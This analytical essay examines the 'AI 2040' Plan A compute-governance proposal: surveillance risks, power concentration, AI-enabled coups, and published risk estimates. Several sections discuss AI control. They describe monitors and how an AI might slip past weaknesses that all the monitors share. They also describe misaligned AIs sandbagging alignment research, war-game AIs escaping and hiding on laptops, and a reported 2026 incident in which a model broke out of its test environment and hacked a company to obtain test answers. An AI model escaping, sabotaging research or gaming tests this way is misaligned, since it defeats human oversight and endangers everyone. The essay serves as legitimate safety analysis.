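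"Probabilistic" presumably means that companies would keep a random sample of conversations. Random sampling protects individuals much better than it protects political movements. If companies kept 1 percent of conversations, a single conversation would have a 99 percent chance of leaving no record. But if 500 members of a banned party each had one conversation about the party, the chance that at least one left a record would be over 99 percent.

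The caps would matter less at the start of a deal. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents in early 2029, so half could have at least partial protection. If the caps stayed fixed as the number of chips grew, the protected share would shrink every year.

The critic's larger complaint is that a government could drop these protections and keep the rest of the plan. If China trained a forbidden model, the United States could threaten its data centres, but nobody could make a comparable threat against a government that began storing its citizens' conversations.

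One of the scenario's authors replied that Plan A would still work with much more private compute and without its ban on new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raising the privacy caps therefore seems an easy improvement, though it would leave fewer records for catching misuse and safety research. Lifting the ban on open weights would be more dangerous. The author thinks terrorists would probably use such models to engineer pandemics eventually, but that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes.

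Open weights matter for privacy because a company can run them on servers it controls, and customers can choose a provider that specialises in secrecy. The critic added that, as with encryption, having many ordinary users makes it harder for a government to treat every user as a suspect. Another reader answered that very few people run their own models and that governments will probably restrict powerful ones anyway. The critic agreed that open weights were unlikely to survive but saw no reason to stop defending them.

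### Would this be worse than today?

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander replies that people already accept closer monitoring than Plan A's chip rules require. For example, his bank has a record of whom he paid for a $9.99 sandwich. AI companies also monitor their users. After a shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen employees had debated months earlier whether to alert the authorities to the shooter's use of ChatGPT. Alexander points out that Plan A's rule against storing conversations would end such monitoring for the users it covers.

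He counts three real losses of freedom. The chip industry, now about as regulated as the average industry, would join the most regulated 5 percent. Governments might have to tax consumer hardware for a while, and companies would stop training new open-weight models. He adds that nobody expects governments to adopt the plan until the danger is much more obvious.

This is a good defence of the chip rules, since registering a factory doesn't reveal what anyone writes to a chatbot. But it doesn't answer the objection about taps in the data centres that serve customers. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind makes that objection too, arguing that the inspections can detect a country that breaks the deal but can't prevent a government from abusing its own powers.

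*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* counters that the US government can already see inside data centres if it wants to, commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act, or block a model with export controls. It argues that the taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what Washington can see now. In the comments, a co-author conceded that Plan A involves governments in AI more than at present, and that this is a drawback for anyone who expects them to misuse it. A reader objected that using the existing powers takes a lot of political capital and might fail in court.

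The legal and practical obstacles matter. Another participant in the critic's exchange noted that the US government now normally has to give a reason and make a company hand over its records. The company can also refuse to cooperate. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) cites a New York Times report that talks between Anthropic and the US Defense Department collapsed after the company insisted on safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans. If the government had its own taps in Anthropic's data centres, such a refusal would protect users much less.

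That dispute also shows how a government could obey a privacy rule and still collect a lot of information. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said no further restriction was needed because the law already bars mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security replies that this depends on what counts as surveillance, since officials may not count the records of people's movements and contacts that agencies buy from data brokers. Under Plan A, a government might likewise delete every conversation but keep a list of who used which AI and when.

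Foreigners would have even less protection. Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* points out that limits on domestic surveillance don't protect people in other countries. A Brazilian who used an American AI would depend on the restraint of a government that Brazilians can't vote out.

One reader of the critique hoped that companies might compete on privacy if capability limits gave them all similar models. The reader also suggested that European governments, which would want to use AI for state secrets, might audit one another's data centres to make sure that nobody was spying. The critic doubted that these governments would offer the same security to foreigners.

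### Why would governments share power?

A commenter on the critique generalized the worry about removable safeguards. The commenter argued that for any plan that shares power (Plan X), there is a Plan X* that differs only in giving the power to whoever carries it out, and that those people will always prefer Plan X*. The commenter's example was Plan A without the privacy rules, since it is hard to see why China would insist on them.

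The argument assumes that the people in charge can agree on how to divide the extra power and can take it with little harm to themselves, but neither assumption always holds. The United States would like to be free of limits on training, but this would hurt China, which could retaliate. A safeguard is therefore fairly safe if removing it would hurt someone strong enough to resist. Some of Plan A's safeguards are much better protected in this way than others.

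| Safeguard | Who loses if the US government drops it | How they could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | China and other members | Race, or destroy compute |
| Leading AI companies in several countries | Those countries | Leave the deal, though many would still need foreign chips |
| Publication of training methods | Rival companies, foreign governments and the public | Notice at once and treat it as a breach |
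| Privacy for users | Users | Go to court or vote, if they find out |

The commenter's argument is strongest for privacy. American and Chinese leaders might both like to read their own citizens' conversations, and neither has much reason to defend the other's citizens.

One of the scenario's authors answered that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, would be far less bad than one global dictator. The critic replied that China would object to any arrangement in which democracies could outvote it. The commenter accepted that a well-informed public could insist on a plan with safeguards, but strongly doubted that American voters would.

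The number of leading companies is easier to measure. Alexander reports a Plan A prediction that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the largest. If the other nine each had exactly a quarter as much as the largest, it would have 31 percent of the group's total, far from a monopoly. But Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even several companies in several countries might amount to an oligarchy if "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" got together.

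Alexander also worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open weights but not the duty to publish research. A treaty could reduce this risk by making the ban lapse wherever companies stopped publishing. And he doubts that citizens of a repressive country could simply switch to a foreign AI. He says foreign companies comply when the US government tells them to block American users.

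Publication works best against secret loyalties, which are hidden instructions or goals that make an AI serve its developer or a political leader. Kokotajlo compares publication to the ingredients list on food. If someone found that Anthropic's Claude favoured Anthropic, anyone could look at how the company had trained it and judge whether the bias was deliberate. Auditors alone might miss such a bias, or ignore it if they shared the developer's politics. The transparency plan says that publication "basically kills this threat", unless the American and Chinese governments conspire to hide something. That claim is too strong, because most of the training data would stay closed, and a developer could hide a loyalty in it.

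### AI-enabled coups

The main defence of the regime is that a race would be worse. Kokotajlo expects a race to leave one to three companies in control of AI that does nearly all the work, and eventually of robot armies. The companies could decide in secret what their AIs valued, and a slight bias in a popular chatbot could swing an election without anyone noticing. If all the companies were in one country, that country would have a strong reason to crush its rivals before they caught up.

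Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* explains how a very small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and AI could remove that need in three ways. A leader could replace those people with AIs that obey only the leader. A developer could build secret loyalties into AIs that the army or the government later adopts. Or a few insiders could have sole access to AI far better than everyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning.

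Plan A does the most to reduce exclusive access to AI, because many companies would have similar AI and their customers could use it. It also makes secret loyalties harder to hide. It does much less to stop a leader from openly replacing people with obedient machines. A leader wouldn't need superintelligence for this. AI that matches top experts, along with capable robots, might be enough, and in the scenario the world has both in huge numbers for several years before 2040. A president could publicly order that military AIs obey the commander-in-chief, and even perfect transparency would reveal the order without stopping it.

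Citizens would also have less power to resist. A general strike can bring down a government that depends on its workers, but few Americans still have jobs in the later years of the scenario. Kokotajlo worries that governments would have less reason to care about people who were "just mouths to feed". The citizens' dividend would give those people an income, but it would come from the government they might need to oppose.

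Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo whether transparency would stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. "I don't think it's enough," he said. He would add honest AI advisers that help voters notice when they are losing power, and agreements not to train or use AIs for mass persuasion. He would also develop auditing agents that answer one legally permitted question about a person's data, such as whether the person is a terrorist, and then delete themselves. Rodriguez pointed out that a would-be dictator might find a way around the limits. In the scenario, voters use reliable lie detectors to question politicians, but Kokotajlo says powerful people could instead use them to purge potential whistleblowers.

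He claims only that Plan A would concentrate power less than the faster plans would, not that it would make power less concentrated than it is today. Whether that is good enough depends on what would happen without the plan. Ramez Naam, whom thezvi quotes, accepts the "anti-authoritarian intent" behind the plan but thinks its proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and limit searches. He compares the plan with a free society in which AI goes reasonably well. thezvi answers that such a society isn't an option if superintelligence is coming. Naam's comparison is the right one for anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away.

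A halt would avoid many of these dangers by leaving governments with weaker AI. One of the scenario's authors agreed that Plan S is the only alternative anyone could seriously call less frightening on surveillance. A halt would still give officials power over chips and, in MIRI's version, over what researchers may publish.

### Countries outside the bargain

Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China. Plan A would offer their governments a share of the world's compute if they joined, and their companies could use published research to reach the same capability ceiling as everyone else. By 2040 these countries would have 45 percent of all compute, but only 12 percent if the deal collapsed and the founders destroyed the new data centres. The founders' promise to spread power therefore depends heavily on their continued cooperation.

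Their say in decisions is less clear. Under Plan A it would depend on bargaining power, and under MIRI's draft they would have no vote on the council unless the founders admitted them. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the relevant chip companies and factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes", and that the two powers would simply tell them where to send their chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, so both could demand a say, though Alexander may be right about how much pressure great powers can apply.

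The legal basis for binding other countries is weak. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. The founders could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, since states are generally free to restrict their exports, but a treaty among themselves could not forbid India from training a model on Indian chips.

The UN Security Council can bind every UN member state. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution on AI would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Russia, France or Britain, so the founders would at least have to bargain with other governments.

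The moral case is stronger than the legal one. If superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, no country can claim that building it is a purely domestic matter, and that includes the founders. Under Plan A they would keep developing more capable AI and eventually hand some power to it, and a mistake could kill people in countries that had no part in the decision. The argument for limiting what Brazil may build therefore also supports giving Brazil a vote on the handover. A halt imposes less of this risk on outsiders, though it also denies them the benefits of better AI.

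The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a general standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). A global institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect basic rights, follow its own rules and achieve something its members could not easily achieve without it. It should also give outsiders enough information to hold it to account. Plan A does well on information, and on benefits if the plan is right about the danger. It does worse on consent, because one founding country is not a democracy and other countries might join only to keep access to chips.

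Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal whether a state has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule. Members must also trust the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. A country with no influence over any of these has little reason to trust them.

### Could anyone dismantle it?

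One of Plan A's four principles is to keep progress reversible, but this refers to compute. The plan describes in detail how to destroy data centres if the deal ends, but it has no comparable method for taking powers away from governments if the deal succeeds.

Governments sometimes give up emergency powers, as most did when they ended their Covid lockdowns within about two years. But lockdowns were expensive and unpopular, whereas taps in data centres would cost little to keep, and most people would never notice them. The dividend would give people an even stronger reason to keep the regime, because it would come from the sale of compute permits, and ending the limits on compute would also end most people's income.

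Expiry dates are the usual remedy, but they guarantee only a debate, not a change. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, has had an expiry date since 2008. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026 Scott was still asking Congress to close the loopholes through which the government obtains Americans' data before renewing the law again.

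Governments could set different expiry rules for the two kinds of power, since letting the whole deal expire would be risky, as the end of New START showed. The limits on training could stay in force until members agreed to lift them, while any authority to read or store users' conversations would lapse every few years unless legislatures renewed it. Inspectors could still enforce the slowdown if that authority lapsed, since they don't need the conversations.

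The handover to AI in 2040 would be much harder to undo. AIs that refused to launch missiles for a coup leader would be a powerful protection against tyranny. But if AIs also enforced the regime's rules, they might refuse to help people who had good reasons to change them. Before handing over any power, governments would have to settle who could take it back and by what procedure, and test that the AIs obeyed.

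## How much risk of catastrophe would remain?

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, told 80,000 Hours that the chance of "total catastrophe" would still be something like 15 percent if the world adopted the plan. He compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, in which one bullet in six chambers gives a 17 percent risk. He recommends the plan because he thinks the faster ones are much worse.

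His overall outlook is darker because he expects people won't solve the main problems in time. The two statements are compatible because his group gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. If the chance is 10 percent and the risk without the plan is 55 percent, the total risk is 51 percent, nearly all of it from futures without the plan.

### The published estimates

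Kokotajlo said his group gives the 15 percent figure and that different people have different answers. He didn't say it came from a model or define total catastrophe. He had just been discussing dictatorship as well as rogue AI, so the figure may cover both.

One of his co-authors, Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, had published lower numbers nine months earlier. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under his Plan A, which has the most political will behind it, and at 75 percent under his Plan E, in which almost nobody works on the problem. His plan letters don't match those in *AI 2040*. For example, his Plan D relies on a small safety team inside a company, while Plan D in *AI 2040* is the default race.

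A takeover is only one kind of catastrophe. If Kokotajlo agreed with Greenblatt about takeovers, the other eight points would have to come from dangers such as dictatorship, war and engineered pandemics. But they may disagree about takeovers.

MIRI rates the risk of losing control under a halt as low but gives no percentage. Its leaders are much more definite about the risk without a halt. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

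For comparison, in a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25 percent, and a mean of 34 percent, for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They weren't asked to assume a slowdown, and their estimates may run high because people who think the risk is tiny rarely make it their career.

| Who | Event | Assumption | Estimate | Basis |
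|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | "Total catastrophe" | The world does Plan A | About 15 percent | Judgement |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | AIs turn on people | Current conditions continue | More than 50 percent | Judgement |
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | AI takeover | His Plan A | 7 percent | Judgement |
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | AI takeover | His Plan E | 75 percent | Judgement |
| MIRI | Loss of control | A halt | "Low" | Judgement |
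| Survey respondents, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | None | 25 percent (median) | Judgements |

### How a working deal could fail

Plan A could end in disaster even if every government kept its promises. To show where, it helps to follow the steps by which Kokotajlo thinks researchers could solve alignment in the 2030s:

1. Companies contain AIs that nobody trusts. Several AIs from other companies watch each one, and testers train further AIs to get past the watchers.
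2. Researchers clean up the training data, study what the AIs are thinking and redesign them until top-expert AIs are honest in practice. Nobody can yet prove that they would stay honest in a completely new situation.
3. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment.
4. Their research leads to systems that people can prove, or almost prove, to be safe. Each trusted generation then helps to design the next.

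Kokotajlo thinks the plan is most likely to fail because regulators approve an AI that seems safe but isn't. This could happen at any time, but he expects it early, before regulators and scientists have gained much experience. If the risk of a fatal approval were 4 percent in the first year and fell by a quarter every year, the total over ten years would be 14 percent, with almost two-thirds of it in the first three years. That would be a good reason to lengthen the halt at the start of the deal. However, the AIs become more capable each year until the mid-2030s, so a late mistake could be harder to survive than an early one.

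Regulators could also approve a dangerous method, such as continual learning, which the American and Chinese presidents argue about in the scenario. They might assess a model correctly when they test it but fail to predict how it would change as it kept learning.

A mistake in the second step would undermine the third. If the AIs only seemed honest, they could hold back their best ideas or recommend safety methods with flaws they knew how to exploit. In one of the roughly 100 war games that Kokotajlo's group has run, misaligned AIs couldn't work out how to make their successors share their goals, so they slowed their research while the humans urged them to go faster. This was a human player's idea of what AIs might do, but it shows that sabotage can look like ordinary slow progress.

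The scenario also proposes deals that would reward misaligned AIs for cooperating, which it calls a third line of defence. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* finds this overconfident, questioning why the AIs of 2035 would keep their word and whether an AI would have enough continuity over time for a promise to mean anything. Another reader noted that the plan seems to reward misaligned AIs but not aligned ones. One answer is that an aligned AI already wants what people want. However, a partly aligned AI might do better by staying misaligned.

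The fourth step requires AIs to be honest and also to reason well about questions no experiment can settle, such as which experiences are bad for the being that has them. The AIs must be able to do this before people give them any lasting power. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the authors agreed that this may be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The author hopes that many people will make progress on it during the years with human-level AIs.

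The team discusses the handover in most detail in its alignment roadmap, which it wrote for a company in Plan C with much less time. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the team calls the roadmap "a very rough draft". The handover is therefore the least developed step, although all the earlier steps are meant to lead to it.

### If ten years are too few

Alignment may take longer than the deal allows. Governments could then extend the pause, and Kokotajlo would also extend it if people were frightened by how quickly society was changing. His group has modelled the best length for a slowdown, and he recalls a result close to ten years.

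But he would also shorten the pause if the deal seemed about to collapse, and both problems could arise at once. If the yearly risk of failure stayed at about 6 percent, a ten-year extension would have a 46 percent chance of failing. Governments might then have to choose between approving AIs they didn't trust and waiting for a race to begin.

People could also lose control gradually. A company that lets AIs run it might outcompete one that waits for human approval, and a minister who follows an AI's advice might make fewer mistakes than one who doesn't. Each step could be sensible, yet after enough of them people might be unable to change course. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Pausing AI at the level of top experts wouldn't prevent it, because those AIs could already do almost every job.

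One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement described how this could also affect beliefs. Religious believers might tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and others might copy them to prove their loyalty. If political movements did the same, a society could lose much of its ability to change its mind, even though its AIs were doing exactly what their users asked. It is unclear whether Kokotajlo's 15 percent includes outcomes like this.

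### Could anyone contain millions of expert AIs?

One critic of Plan A thinks its rules would hardly matter. In Plan A's scenario, millions of AIs as capable as top human experts work for years without anyone building superintelligence. The critic finds this impossible to believe and expects superintelligence would follow within a few years.

One of the scenario's authors asked who would build it, since legal research would be public and closely regulated, and a secret project would have only about a 10 percent chance of reaching even top-expert AI by 2040. The critic replied that people would lose control of the AIs themselves. The critic thought a million digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would not stay within any political order, regardless of regulation and transparency.

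The author's reply handles secret projects well but doesn't address escape. Another participant argued that under Plan A, an AI trying to escape would have to fool monitors from many different families of models, and a trick that works on one might not work on all of them. The participant accepted that this protection could fail if every AI in a data centre were misaligned, because they might work together.

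AIs that tried to escape containment at random would give themselves away if their monitors' mistakes were independent. Suppose, for illustration, that four monitors check each AI and each misses one escape attempt in ten. Only one attempt in 10,000 would then get past all four. If a million AIs each made one attempt, about 100 would succeed, but the monitors would catch the other 999,900, and people would presumably shut everything down long before the last attempt.

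The greater danger is an AI that behaves well until it finds a weakness that all the monitors share. Adding more monitors of the same kind wouldn't help. The plan therefore relies on testers who keep trying to break the system, and it matters whether they are as inventive as the AIs they imitate.

Kokotajlo thinks people can solve this problem for human-level AIs, because a human expert could identify the right behaviour for each task. That is plausible for a single task, but less plausible for the combined work of millions of AIs that think a hundred times faster than people, because experts could check only a tiny part of it.

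An incident in 2026 gives the critic some support. An OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to its test. Kokotajlo said this was worse than anything he had expected by 2026. The incident shows that companies can underestimate what their AIs will do to complete a task. It doesn't show that the layers of monitoring Plan A would require would fail, because the model didn't face them.

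### Do the authors' numbers fit together?

The authors' estimates can be checked against each other. If *f* is the chance that the deal fails, the total risk of catastrophe is:

total risk = *f* × (risk after failure) + (1 − *f*) × (risk if the deal lasts)

With a total of 15 percent and a 50 percent chance of failure, the two risks on the right must average 15 percent.

| Risk if the deal lasts | Risk after the deal fails |
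|---|---|
| 0 percent | 30 percent |
| 5 percent | 25 percent |
| 10 percent | 20 percent |
| 15 percent | 15 percent |

So even if a lasting deal carried no risk, the risk after a failed deal could be at most 30 percent. But Kokotajlo thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn against people under current conditions. If a failed deal led back to a race with a 50 percent risk, the total risk would be at least 25 percent.

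One explanation is that the 50 percent estimate includes deals that weaken badly but don't end. If only half of the failures are outright collapses, and only those lead to a race, collapses contribute 12.5 points of risk and everything else contributes 2.5. The figures are then consistent, but collapse accounts for five times as much risk as all other causes combined, whereas Kokotajlo says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

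A race might also be safer after several years of Plan A than it would be now. Kokotajlo thinks it would be no worse and perhaps somewhat better, because scientists would understand AI better and more people would be prepared. But dangerous approvals would be the main source of risk only if a collapse contributed less than 7.5 points, so the race that followed would need a risk below 30 percent, which would be a large improvement. Davidson's essay for Forethought suggests the later race would be more dangerous, since it would have far more compute if nobody destroyed the data centres.

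Perhaps Kokotajlo meant that the risk would be 15 percent if the deal lasted. If the deal had an even chance of failing, and the risk after failure were 50 percent, the total risk would be about 33 percent.

The comparison is imperfect because Kokotajlo gave two of the figures in an interview, while a co-author gave the estimate of failure in an online discussion, and they may not have meant the same thing by failure. AIs could also turn on people without causing a total catastrophe. Still, the authors' other estimates suggest that 15 percent is optimistic, and a figure as high as a third would be consistent with what they have said.

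### How much risk would a halt leave?

MIRI's supporters think a rising ceiling is much more dangerous than Kokotajlo does. As he describes their view, before researchers completed the second of his four steps, officials would approve AIs that only seemed aligned. The honest AI researchers that the rest of the plan depends on would then never exist, and more time with top-expert AIs would be useless if the fatal mistake had already been made.

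Kokotajlo admits that anyone who is really afraid of such a mistake should prefer a shutdown. While a shutdown lasts, nobody needs to approve more capable models. The remaining risk comes from a collapse of the agreement, a secret project, and the decision to start again.

Secret projects are a particular problem for a halt, because they could catch up while the legal projects stood still. Under Plan A, governments could let legal research move a little faster if they suspected this was happening. But Kokotajlo points out that anyone who expects a small secret project to succeed within two years should also expect the largest companies to succeed within months if nobody stops them. Anyone more worried about secret projects should therefore also see today's race as more dangerous.

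How a halt compares with Plan A depends on which reading of the 15 percent is right. Suppose that if a halt collapses, the race that follows carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and that there are no other dangers.

| Risk under Plan A | Highest chance of collapse at which a halt is safer | Yearly chance over 10 years | Yearly chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 30 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.2 percent |
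| 33 percent | 66 percent | 10 percent | 3.5 percent |

A 30-year halt would have to be extremely stable to carry less risk than the lower figure, but only moderately stable to carry less than the higher one. The halt looks better still to someone who thinks a working Plan A is as dangerous as a race. On that view, Plan A would carry a 50 percent risk whether or not it lasted, while a halt with an even chance of collapse would carry 25 percent.

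These figures assume that the halt begins in time. In about four of the group's war games, governments agreed to shut down AI development only after an AI had escaped. When the games ended, an international group controlled most of the world's compute, the United States, China or both had a small secret project, and the escaped AI was moving between collections of laptops to avoid the police. Kokotajlo isn't sure who would have won. The AI had very little compute and needed human allies, but he wouldn't bet heavily against it because it was the smartest mind on the planet.

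### What can such estimates support?

Nobody can check estimates of catastrophic risk from superintelligence against past outcomes, the way a weather forecaster can count how often it rained after a forecast of "15 percent." In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked for classes of past events that might provide a starting point and described superhuman AI as in a real sense unprecedented. Globaia warns in *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a collection of published estimates, that the estimates aren't strictly comparable because they cover different outcomes, periods and conditions.

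We would learn little about whose estimate was right even from the outcome. Survival under Plan A would be only 1.7 times as likely if the risk were 15 percent as if it were 50 percent, and if the world didn't survive, nobody would be left to compare the estimates. Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI developments in 2025, which is good evidence that he understands short-term trends but much weaker evidence that he can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that can happen only once.

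War games don't solve this problem either. About ten of them began with the American and Chinese governments already interested in Plan A, and Kokotajlo says these went much better on average than the others. He recalls roughly three bad endings. In about two, governments limited compute without making research transparent. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment research made little progress. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game, the AIs were aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

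The games aren't a random sample of possible futures, because the players decide how the governments behave and whether the AIs are aligned. Even if they were, three failures in ten games would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The games are more useful for finding ways to fail than for estimating how likely those failures are.

The estimates are more useful for decisions that don't depend on their exact size. By the earlier calculation, a ten-year delay breaks even for people alive today if it cuts the risk of extinction by 3.8 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 50 percent to 15 percent would lower it by 35 points, so the delay would still be worthwhile even if the authors had exaggerated its effect ninefold. If the risk from racing were only 5 percent, the same proportional cut would lower it by 3.5 points, which is slightly too little. How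 risky racing is therefore matters more to this decision than whether Plan A leaves a risk of 10 or 20 percent.

The numbers can't settle the choice between Plan A and a halt, because modest changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. They also can't establish that a 15 percent risk is acceptable, because that is a moral question, and the people exposed to the risk might want to answer it for themselves.

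Some parts of the estimate could become measurable during a deal. Testers could record how often AIs get past their monitors, and outside experts could count the fatal flaws they find in safety cases regulators have approved. Researchers could train AIs to hide a goal and see how often other teams discover it. Governments could then refuse to raise the ceiling until those failure rates were low enough, even if they still disagreed about the total risk.
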